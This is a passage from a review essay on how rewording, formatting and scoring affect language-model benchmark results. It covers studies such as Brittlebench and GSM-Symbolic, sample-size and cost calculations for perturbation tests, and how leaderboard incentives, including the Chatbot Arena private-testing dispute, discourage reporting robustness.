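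The word-level edits do real harm to performance, but they are also severe. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of getting a typo, so an edited question has far more errors than ordinary typing would produce.

Ten of the 12 kinds of edit other than padding lowered GPT-5's score by surprisingly similar amounts, between 3.6 and 5.7 points, even though the edits were very different. Adding spaces around punctuation marks lowered it by 3.7 points, and free paraphrasing by 4.6. A cause common to all these runs, such as a difference in how GPT-5 formatted its answers, might explain this better than ten separate weaknesses. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and note that their results may understate what it can do.

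The drop of about 21% reported in the abstract appears to come from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models. Padding with quotation marks lowered its average from 43.5% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

On HumanEval, the word-level edits lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied those edits into their programs. One wrote "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which has the right logic but can't run. Anyone who wanted a working program would rightly count this as a failure, but the model didn't misunderstand the task.

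### How well Romanou and colleagues checked the edits

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as preserving meaning if the recorded answer stays right and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 items with the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted function words, split words and merged words) and rejected five, which gives their figure of 99.8% valid. One problem they describe is that splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question.

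Three experts also labelled 35 items for each combination of benchmark and edit, and agreed with GPT-5 on 94%. GPT-5 accepted nearly every item, so nearly all the disagreements would be over items that it accepted and the experts rejected. If the 94% refers to the choice between valid and faulty, the experts must have rejected about 6% of the items. Tang and Qu found the same weakness in LLM judges of minimal pairs.

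A fault rate of 6% would matter because a model at Claude Opus 4.5's level would lose about three points if it had to guess on each faulty item. That is roughly what Opus 4.5 lost on average from these four edits.

The paraphrases were better. Three annotators rated them from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Romanou and colleagues included some deliberately bad paraphrases to check that the annotators used the whole scale.

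### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and how much from some questions simply being harder. Suppose a model answers four items in four wordings:

| Item | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Paraphrase | Share right (p) | Variance within the item, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 | 0 |
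| 2 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |

Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance of Y is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_prompt is the average of the last column, (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125. V_item is the variance of the shares in the column before it, which is also 0.125. The brittleness score is the part due to wording as a share of the total:

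Brittleness = V_prompt/(V_item + V_prompt) = 0.125/0.25 = 50%

Accuracy in this example is 50% for every wording, but the decomposition still detects the flips on items 2 and 3, as the unrobustness score U would. Unlike U, it uses all the wordings at once.

The scores were roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues rightly call this a substantial fraction, but a share of the variance is easy to misread as an amount of error. A model that answers 98 of 100 items correctly in every wording, and the other two correctly in half of the wordings, has an accuracy of 99% and a brittleness score of about 51%. That score is slightly higher than that of the model in the table, which flips on half of its items.

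Like U, the brittleness score rises when models guess. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models are all so good that they differ mainly in robustness. But GPQA is hard for the smaller Llama models, so guessing seems at least as likely an explanation there.

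They ran each item only once per wording, so V_prompt also includes any random variation. They acknowledge this and treat their estimate as an upper limit.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about rankings comes from how the studies measure change. Romanou and colleagues count any change in the order of the six open models. By that standard, synonyms also changed the MMLU ranking in the study by Kostić and colleagues, because two pairs of models swapped places.

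The correlation also depends on the number of models. Six models form only 15 pairs, so a single swap between neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 13/15, or 0.87. With 23 models, it takes about 16 swaps to lower τ that far. Romanou and colleagues report Spearman's correlation, which uses the size of each change in rank. It averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, about what two swaps between neighbours would produce in a group of six.

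Padding reordered the models more, with correlations of 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for blank lines. Qwen3 8B normally beat Qwen3 4B by about three points, but quotation marks lowered its score by 16.5 points and the smaller model's by only 7.2, which put the smaller model clearly ahead. That reversal is large enough to matter to someone choosing between the two, while many of the changes behind the 63% may be swaps between models that were nearly tied.

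The two studies disagree mostly about the effect of synonyms. Both tested Llama 3.3 70B, which lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, but only 0.8 points, averaged over six benchmarks, when Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o change the vocabulary. Its losses from changes to sentence structure were much closer, at 1.6 and 0.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.1 points with the synonyms and gained 2.7 with the change of vocabulary.

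Differences between models can't explain this, because the same models were tested. The mix of benchmarks may explain some of it, and the edits probably explain more. GPT-4o reworded each question naturally, whereas the synonym edits replaced words throughout the item, including in the answer options. Romanou and colleagues add that an LLM's paraphrase may make a question easier by using more standard language.

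### How much comes from the scoring

A model can also give the right answer and get no credit for it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording that researchers have reported is due to faulty marking. They tested seven LLMs on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. They marked the answers with the usual automatic method, which compares the probabilities of the options or looks for an answer in a fixed format. They also asked an LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

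On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under automatic marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the automatic marker could recognise equivalent expressions, and the models' scores were stable under both methods. This is good evidence that careful marking removes much of the apparent sensitivity to templates.

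The evidence is weaker on whether individual answers are stable. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, with 52% for GPQA. Hua and colleagues call the 73% agreement notably high, but on more than a quarter of the questions the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. The rankings on GPQA also remained unstable. With the LLM judge, the correlation for the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

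As in WinoWhat, scoring by probability puts an unusually worded option at a disadvantage. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that even two phrasings of the same answer can get different scores, so a model could understand "ladder of necessities" and still give another option a higher score.

Several results suggest that the way answers were marked affected Brittlebench's scores. Its marking program accepted only answers inside a particular tag, so Llama 3.1 8B may have scored below chance because many of its responses had no answer the program could read. On GSM8K in its original wording, Qwen3 32B scored 65.1% in Brittlebench and 94.2% in *Same Question, Different Answers*. The second figure comes from a subset of the problems, but that can hardly explain a gap of 29 points.

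The SQuAD results of Kostić and colleagues also depend on how answers are scored. Synonyms lowered the models' scores by an average of 4.2 points on exact match, 3.4 on F1, and 1.8 on a measure that credits answers with a similar meaning. The three scales aren't directly comparable, but some of the loss evidently came from correct answers that were worded differently.

Marking can't be the only reason scores fell on MMLU, though. Kostić and colleagues marked the synonym and syntax versions in the same way, and the synonyms lowered scores nearly five times as much.

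### Answers that change while accuracy doesn't

*Same Question, Different Answers* examines individual questions rather than average scores. It gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks of facts and maths, none of them multiple-choice. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the same meaning, and a second program checked that each paraphrase and its original implied each other. Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

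Average accuracy mostly changed by less than five points, but the verdict on a model's answer to the original question often differed from the most common verdict across the paraphrases. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular falsehoods, the two verdicts differed on 23% of questions for Qwen3 1.7B, although its overall accuracy was 16.9% whichever verdict was used.

The changes went in both directions, and models often failed on the original question but succeeded on a paraphrase. Memorisation of the benchmark, a popular explanation, may contribute to these changes but can't be the whole cause, because rewording memorised questions should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones.

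Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, which again contradicts the idea that size makes models fragile. Faulty paraphrases may explain much of the inconsistency that remains in the strongest models. When the researchers kept only GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved, the mismatch rate fell by about a third for GPT-4.1 (from 3.1% to 2.0%) and by about half for GPT-4.1-mini (from 2.7% to 1.4%), but rose slightly for Qwen3 0.6B (from 17.7% to 18.8%). The overall pattern survived this stricter check, as the researchers emphasise.

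The same group extended the work to MMLU. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, define the accessibility of a question, A, as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. If a user asks in k different wordings, the chance of at least one right answer and the chance that all are right, averaged over the questions, are:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

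Reliable@k = average of A^k

A model that answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none has an average accuracy of 50%. So does a model that answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Over five wordings, the first model scores 50% on both Access@5 and Reliable@5, while the second scores 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5. Someone who can check the answers and try again would prefer the second model, but someone who needs a dependable answer on the first try would prefer the first.

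This happens with real models too. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same average accuracy across wordings, but Llama 3 8B scores 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. Of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages on five benchmarks, about half ranked in opposite orders on the two measures, even though the wordings were the same.

The median model answered 37% of the MMLU questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. Guessing inflates this figure. A model that guessed independently on eight wordings of a four-option question would get some right and some wrong about 90% of the time.

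Faghih and colleagues also compared the effect of wording with random variation, which Romanou and colleagues could not do with a single run. They asked four models questions from three benchmarks other than MMLU, wording each question seven ways and taking five random samples for each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, verdicts differed more often between wordings than between samples of the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between samples. Wording therefore has a real effect, but a sizeable part of the total variation comes from random sampling.

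### Reasoning and newer models

Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly more robust to typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. These edits lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it, so the drop shrank from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Both drops are smaller than the average drop of 5.1 points that the same three edits caused for Claude Opus 4.5 in the main results. This analysis leaves out questions without a readable answer, which may partly explain the difference. It also seems to weight every question equally, rather than every benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from leaving out the unreadable answers.

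In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues found that switching on Qwen3's built-in reasoning made the models more accurate and more consistent on average. On MMLU, however, it lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 points and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points. Reasoning made 25% of the questions more accessible and 32% less accessible.

All the models in these studies are well behind the best models of late 2026. If the results for the larger Qwen3 models are a guide, a stronger model should lose less accuracy when questions are reworded, and faulty edits would account for a larger share of the remaining loss. Rerunning the MMLU synonym test on such a model would therefore mean little until someone had removed faulty items like "ladder of necessities".

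## What perturbation costs and how many items are enough

Abdou and colleagues gave the size of the datasets as the first reason why studies like theirs were rare. Rewriting a large benchmark by hand is impractical, but a study can use a random sample of it. The required sample size depends on how large the effect is, how often systems change their answers and how many separate conclusions the researchers want to draw.

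### The labour bill for a whole benchmark

Suppose a team wants to reword each of 14,000 items, about as many as MMLU has, in seven ways. Each edit takes two minutes, the middle of the range that Gardner and colleagues gave for most datasets. Three crowd workers then answer each edited item for $0.12 each, the rate that Abdou and colleagues paid.

| | Whole benchmark | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
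| Original items | 14,000 | 1,000 |
| Edited items | 98,000 | 7,000 |
| Time to write the edits | 3,270 hours | 233 hours |
| Cost of three labels per edit | about $35,000 | $2,520 |

The whole benchmark would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work, and the sample about six weeks. These figures are illustrative and based on 2020 rates. They also assume short items that any careful reader can answer. A question about clinical medicine needs an expert, who costs far more than $0.12.

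### How many items a conclusion needs

McNemar's test, which Kostić and colleagues used, suits this kind of study because it compares a system's answers to the same items before and after an edit. The statistic depends only on b, the number of items that went from right to wrong, and c, the number that went the other way:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

If the edit made no difference, b and c would be about equal and z would be near zero. A result is conventionally called significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance alone would produce about one time in 20.

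Suppose an edit changes a system's answers from right to wrong on 6.5% of items and from wrong to right on 3.5%, a net drop of 3 points in accuracy. For each sample size, the table shows the average result and how often a study would find a significant drop.

| Items | b | c | z | Chance of detecting the drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 15 |
| 285 | 18.5 | 10 | 1.6 | 36 |
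| 870 | 56.6 | 30.5 | 2.8 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 35 | 3.0 | 85 |
| 14,000 | 910 | 490 | 11.2 | over 99 |

Researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which they call 80% power. If p is the share of items that switch and δ is the net drop, the number of items needed is about

n = [1.96√p + 0.84√(p − δ²)]²/δ²

With p = 0.10 and δ = 0.03, this gives 870 items. A sample of 1,000 would therefore be enough, and the other 13,000 items would only help detect much smaller effects.

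The comparison is this efficient because each item serves as its own control. If the team had tested the original wording on one set of items and the new wording on another, they would have needed about 2,900 items in each set to detect a fall from 80% to 77%.

The number of items needed rises quickly when a system often changes its answers in both directions. In the study by Abdou and colleagues, people went from right to wrong on 4.8% of the reworded Winograd schemas and from wrong to right on 0.9%. By the formula, detecting that drop takes about 290 items, close to the 285 in the study. BERT's figures were 9.9% and 8.7%, and detecting its net drop of 1.2 points would take about 10,000 items. But 285 items were enough to show that BERT was unstable, because it changed its answer on 18.6% of them, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

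The formula is unreliable when few answers change. If five items go from right to wrong and none go the other way, z is 2.24, which looks significant. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16. An exact calculation like this is easy and avoids the problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn more generally that the usual error bars are too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

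### Several conclusions need several samples

The figure of 870 covers one edit, one task and one system. Seven edits need 870 items each, or about 6,100 edited items in total. Running seven tests also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 30% if none of the edits has any effect and the tests are independent. Dividing the significance threshold by seven removes most of that risk but raises the requirement to about 1,380 items per edit.

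Adding tasks multiplies the total again. FLUKE has 94 combinations of test and task, so using 870 items for each instead of about 100 would require about 82,000 edits.

Drops are even harder to detect within subgroups. MMLU covers 57 subjects with an average of about 250 questions each, so even the full benchmark is too small to detect a 3-point drop in a typical subject. It takes about 3,500 items to show that an edit lowers a system's score by 3 points more in one half of a benchmark than in the other, four times as many as it takes to show a 3-point drop overall.

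### A hundred templates and 5,000 problems

Another way to get more items is to write templates and let a program fill them in. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the names and numbers in 100 school maths problems from GSM8K with slots. They set a range for each number and added conditions, for instance that the answer must be a whole number. A program then generated 50 versions of each problem, or 5,000 in total. They reviewed ten versions of each template by hand, and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models solved.

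They also made harder versions with extra steps. In one template, the problem is to find the cost of a phone call whose price per minute falls after ten minutes. The hardest version adds a second price cut and a discount on large bills.

A further set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

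The table gives the accuracy of six of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two clauses added (%) | Irrelevant clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
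| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, but changing the numbers had a larger one. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally.

### Whether the drops are real

The original score is based on only 100 problems, however many new versions the program generates. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, got 88 of the originals right and averaged 82.1% on the new versions. The 95% confidence interval for 88 out of 100 is roughly 80% to 93%, which includes 82.1%.

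Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, made this objection and tested each model separately. They found no significant difference in performance between the original problems and the new versions for 21 of the 25 models. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model did significantly worse on the new versions, and the base version of Llama 3 8B did significantly better.

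Two of those four results probably come from a clerical error in the original table. The table gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned model the same score, 25.6%, on the new versions of the items, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two Llama 3 8B models also share a score. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Gemma 7B got 47.7% of the new versions right and its instruction-tuned model got 22.8%.

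Ivanova and colleagues' test also has a weakness. They didn't have the answers to individual problems, so they had to treat the originals and the new versions as unrelated sets, which made the test less sensitive than a paired one. They also compared seven groups of models that were reasonably independent of one another and found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 for the largest models in each family and 0.078 for the smallest).

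Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact, which makes even a difference of about one point significant. They accept that most of the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so any variation is a sign of poor reasoning.

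That is a fair argument for measuring stability, but it doesn't show that accuracy fell. It also sets a standard that people didn't quite meet on the reworded Winograd schemas.

### Larger numbers

The new versions may also involve harder arithmetic. One GSM8K problem is about 62 toys, including 31 building blocks and 14 bouncy balls. Its template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it can't produce the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two small models add numbers of different lengths. For this template, they estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points, close to its overall drop of 5.9, but would lower Llama 3 8B's by only 0.8.

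This is only one template, and Mirzadeh and colleagues have some contrary evidence. They found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a three-step problem, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, a quarter of the model's drop.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the new versions are larger overall. They reran 20 open models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that accounts for each problem's template. Eight models changed significantly when tested individually, but after correction for running 20 tests, only Phi-2 did. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. When Phi-2 instead wrote Python code to do the arithmetic, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. The code format changes more than the arithmetic, but this result suggests that Phi-2 could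 work out what to calculate and then made errors in the calculation.

Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 templates, a drop of that size is hard to establish for any one model, so a non-significant result doesn't mean there was no drop. The agreement between models is suggestive, but every model would also score lower if the 100 original problems happened to be easier than other versions from the same templates. A few hundred more templates might settle this, but a few thousand more versions of the same problems wouldn't.

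### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large for sample size to matter much. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse, and they consider this the most interesting result for the debate about reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight worked solutions to versions of the same problem without the added clause, but this didn't help most of them.

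It is less clear what the failures mean. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a reader could take some of the clauses as relevant. In one problem, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The models subtracted the donated items, and a hurried person might too. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to models. Ivanova and colleagues suggest telling the models that some information may be irrelevant, which would help distinguish misreading the question from being unable to solve it.

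Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes (2026) built their own version in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They also made a control set whose neutral clauses had the same length and numbers. They traced Llama 3.3 70B's errors to the stage where the model selects which operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers. Strengthening a small set of the model's internal components corrected about half of the failures. This suggests that the model had much of the ability it needed and that the distracting clause disrupted it.

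The effect of changing names and numbers varies with the model and the method. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three models on 800 items per condition. Their accuracy averaged 1.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K when they wrote out their reasoning, and 4.3 points lower when they answered directly. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) found that models with four to eight billion parameters did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K even after further training in maths.

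GPT-4o and o1-mini, two of the stronger models of 2024, lost essentially no accuracy when the names and numbers changed. Singh and colleagues found that paraphrasing had little effect on newer models, including GPT-5.1. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and the results for the small models that lost the most accuracy are a poor guide to how the leading models would perform. In the original study, the strongest model, o1-preview, also lost the least accuracy when irrelevant clauses were added.

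### The costs that remain

Language models have made edits much faster to write. Gemini wrote Lin's 3,000 contrast edits in 90 minutes, while a person taking two minutes per edit would have needed 100 hours. People still have to check the results. At a minute per item, the rate that Moradi and Samwald reported, checking all 98,000 edits in the first example would take about 1,630 hours, half the time needed to write them by hand.

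Checking a random sample takes much less work, and it is enough to estimate how many edits are faulty. If a reviewer checks 300 edits and finds no faults, the true rate is probably below 1%. But the estimate doesn't identify the faulty items among the rest. If the edits make 5.5% of four-option questions unanswerable and the model has to guess on those, a score of 80% will fall by 3 points. Testing more items won't remove this error, so 1,000 checked items are better evidence than 14,000 unchecked ones.

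Checking only the items that went from right to wrong after the edit (65 in the 1,000-item example) saves work but makes the system look better than it is, because reviewers remove the faulty items among these and leave in faulty items that the system happened to get right. Reviewers can reduce this bias by also checking a random sample of the other items, without knowing how the system answered.

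Every system also has to answer every version. Romanou and colleagues needed over 1,800 runs for Brittlebench. Each run of an open model took 5 to 15 minutes on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), and they estimate that the open models took 300 GPU-hours in total. That would cost $900 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Długosz and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU-hours to test 20 small models with several prompt formats.

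Reasoning models and agents cost more to test because they generate much more text per item, and an agent may take many steps. Suppose a study has 1,000 items in eight versions (the original and seven edits) and runs each version five times to measure random variation, for a total of 40,000 answers per system. At one cent per answer the bill is $400, but at $3 for a long agent task it is $120,000, far more than the $2,520 for human labels. These prices are assumptions, but for the most expensive systems, running the tests may now be a bigger obstacle than writing them. Cost already affects which models researchers test and how they run them. Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models partly for economic reasons, and Romanou and colleagues note that many other researchers also run GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation.

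### Estimating many wordings from few runs

Running only part of the test and estimating the rest reduces the number of answers needed. Testing 1,000 questions with 100 wordings of the instructions takes 100,000 answers. If each wording gets only 20 randomly chosen questions, the system gives 2,000 answers, the same number as running the whole benchmark twice with one wording.

Twenty questions are far too few to judge a wording separately. But if each question turns up with several wordings, a statistical model can estimate how hard the questions are and adjust for which ones each wording happened to get. In the simplest version,

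P(right answer to question i with wording j) = σ(tⱼ − bᵢ)

Here tⱼ measures how well the system does with wording j, bᵢ is the difficulty of question i, and σ converts any number into a probability. The model predicts the empty cells, and averaging each column estimates the system's accuracy with that wording. PromptEval, a method from 2024, works this way.

This model assumes that a helpful wording helps on every question. In the paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues, rewording made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. A model without such interactions between wording and question may still estimate average accuracy well, but it can't show which answers would change. Measuring stability requires running the same questions in more than one wording.

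A related approach, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions they get right, taking into account how hard those questions are. A computer can then choose the most informative question to ask next, as in some school tests. In Jo and Wilson (2026, *Position*), this method generally ranked seven small open models in the same order as average accuracy, often separated them more clearly, and used fewer questions. But it needs good estimates of each question's difficulty beforehand, which requires running many systems on the questions. The ability score also means something different from accuracy. One Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks but received a higher ability score on the one with harder questions.

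### Capability as an average over phrasings

Jo and Wilson argue that researchers should decide what they mean by capability before they measure it. In the simplest of the definitions they discuss, the result on question i is

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where θᵢ is how well the system does on the question in general, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the particular phrasing xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. The phrasing effects average zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. Capability is then the average of θᵢ over the questions, so a system's score on one particular phrasing is only an estimate of it.

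A benchmark normally has one phrasing per question. If the effects of phrasing on the score were independent, they would mostly cancel out over a thousand questions. But the same few people or the same procedure usually produced all the phrasings, so a system that handles their style well will gain on many questions. Jo and Wilson recommend testing several phrasings of each question. To calculate the margin of error, they resample whole questions and then phrasings within each one, so that ten versions of a question don't count as ten questions.

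More phrasings help less than more questions do if the aim is a precise average. With n questions and m independent phrasings of each, the variance of the average is

V_item/n + V_prompt/(n × m)

using the two parts of the variance from Brittlebench. If both are 0.125, as in the earlier four-item example, 1,000 questions in one phrasing give a margin of error of 3.1 points. Eight phrasings of each reduce it to 2.3 points, while 8,000 different questions would reduce it to 1.1 with the same number of answers. Extra phrasings are still necessary for measuring stability and for avoiding dependence on one writer's style.

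Paraphrases avoid that dependence only if they differ in style, and those from a single language model may all share its standard, tidy English. Jo and Wilson acknowledge that nobody knows the true distribution of natural phrasings and that any set of perturbations can only approximate it.

The choice of phrasings also affects what the average means. Suppose a system gets 90% right in standard English and 60% in a dialect that one user in 20 writes. Weighted by users, its average score is 88.5%, which is close to what most users get but far above what dialect speakers get. A researcher who weighted the two varieties equally would report 75%.

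## Why leaderboards give little reason to perturb

The second reason Abdou and colleagues gave for the rarity of controlled studies was the field's focus on better results. Easier editing doesn't remove this barrier, because a developer who could reword a whole benchmark in an afternoon would still need a reason to publish the resulting score.

### One number on a fixed set

Suppose two systems take the same test in its original wording and in a reworded version.

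| | Original wording (%) | Reworded (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 78 | 84 |
| System B | 88 | 85 | 86.5 |

A leaderboard that uses only the original wording ranks A first, with 90% to B's 88%. If A's developers spent a month raising its score on the reworded items from 78% to 86%, the leaderboard would not show the improvement. B is more stable, but its developers gain little by publishing its 85% on the reworded items, because readers would see 88% and 85% for B next to 90% for A. To benefit, B's developers would have to test A on the reworded items too, and readers might distrust a comparison made by a rival.

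Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, put this in economic terms. Utility is the benefit that someone gets from a product. They compare the benefit that a person gets from using a language system with the credit that the system gets on a leaderboard:

Leaderboard credit = f(rank)

Benefit to a user = g(accuracy, size, speed, robustness, …)

The function f never falls when rank improves, and g never falls when any of its inputs improves. Nobody knows their exact shapes, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Robustness is not an input to f, so a more robust system gets no extra credit unless it also moves up the ranking. Accuracy, too, counts only when it changes the rank. A system that improves from 85% to 87% gains nothing if its neighbours on the leaderboard score 84% and 88%, although its users get fewer wrong answers.

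Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that leaderboards require developers to report other qualities users care about, such as model size and energy use. They argue that developers otherwise have little incentive to report them.

This argument is about what leaderboards reward, and the paper doesn't measure how developers respond. It says that leaderboards don't necessarily encourage brittle systems, and gives examples of useful work that earns no credit on a leaderboard. DistilBERT, for instance, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its performance. Developers built it because smaller models are cheaper to run. Demand from users could encourage robustness in the same way, but probably less strongly, because anyone can see that a model is slow, while it takes a test to see that its answers depend on the wording.

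Leaderboard organisers have little reason to add reworded items either. When Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU with synonyms, nearly every model's score fell but the ranking hardly changed. An organiser who only wants to know which system is best would do twice the work for almost the same ranking.

### A score that most papers left out

The best direct evidence on reporting comes from SuperGLUE, a 2019 leaderboard of eight difficult language tasks. Developers could see their results on any of the tasks only if they also ran their system on Winogender, which checks whether irrelevant information about gender affects how a system interprets a pronoun. This test closely resembles the gender switch in the Winograd study.

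Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, report that a large majority of papers with SuperGLUE test results left out the Winogender score. They name four papers as examples but give no count. Extra work can't explain the omission, since the developers had already run the test. Bowman and Dahl suggest that the developers chose not to publish numbers that might look bad. That is plausible, but some may have thought the score irrelevant to their paper.

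There are exceptions. No leaderboard required Meta to publish its Llama 3 models' weaker results on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, but it did.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

By 2025 the best-known ranking of language models was Chatbot Arena, which has no fixed questions. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores.

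*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only one. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

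Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, because the highest score is usually partly luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The organisation behind the leaderboard, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error for the two identical models overlap, so the difference was statistical noise. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. It also said any developer may test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

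Both sides are partly right about luck. The published margins imply a standard error of about 11 points for each of the identical models, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points above their average by chance. More votes reduce the error, and votes cast after a developer chooses a version correct it, as Arena says. But developers normally choose between versions that really differ, and new votes would not remove a real difference. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model, for example, is more than chance would usually produce.

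Arena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps developers find the model that people like best. The software developer Willison objected that Arena's first response avoided the main issue, which was that the rules encourage companies to submit dozens of models and publish only the highest score. Arena later changed its rules. Under its May 2025 policy, if a developer tests more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena marks the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

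None of this involved rewording, so it bears on perturbation only indirectly. Singh and colleagues documented how many versions each company tested, but they could not see the private scores and did not show that Meta or Google released its highest-scoring version. The motive is easier to establish, because a high position is worth real money to companies, especially from investors, as Reiter (2025) notes in a blog post on the affair. A company with so much at stake probably won't volunteer a second, lower score, though this is an inference.

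### Reordering a leaderboard without changing the questions

Rankings on fixed tests can also depend on details unrelated to ability. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) changed the format of MMLU questions without changing their content and compared the resulting rankings of 11 open models.

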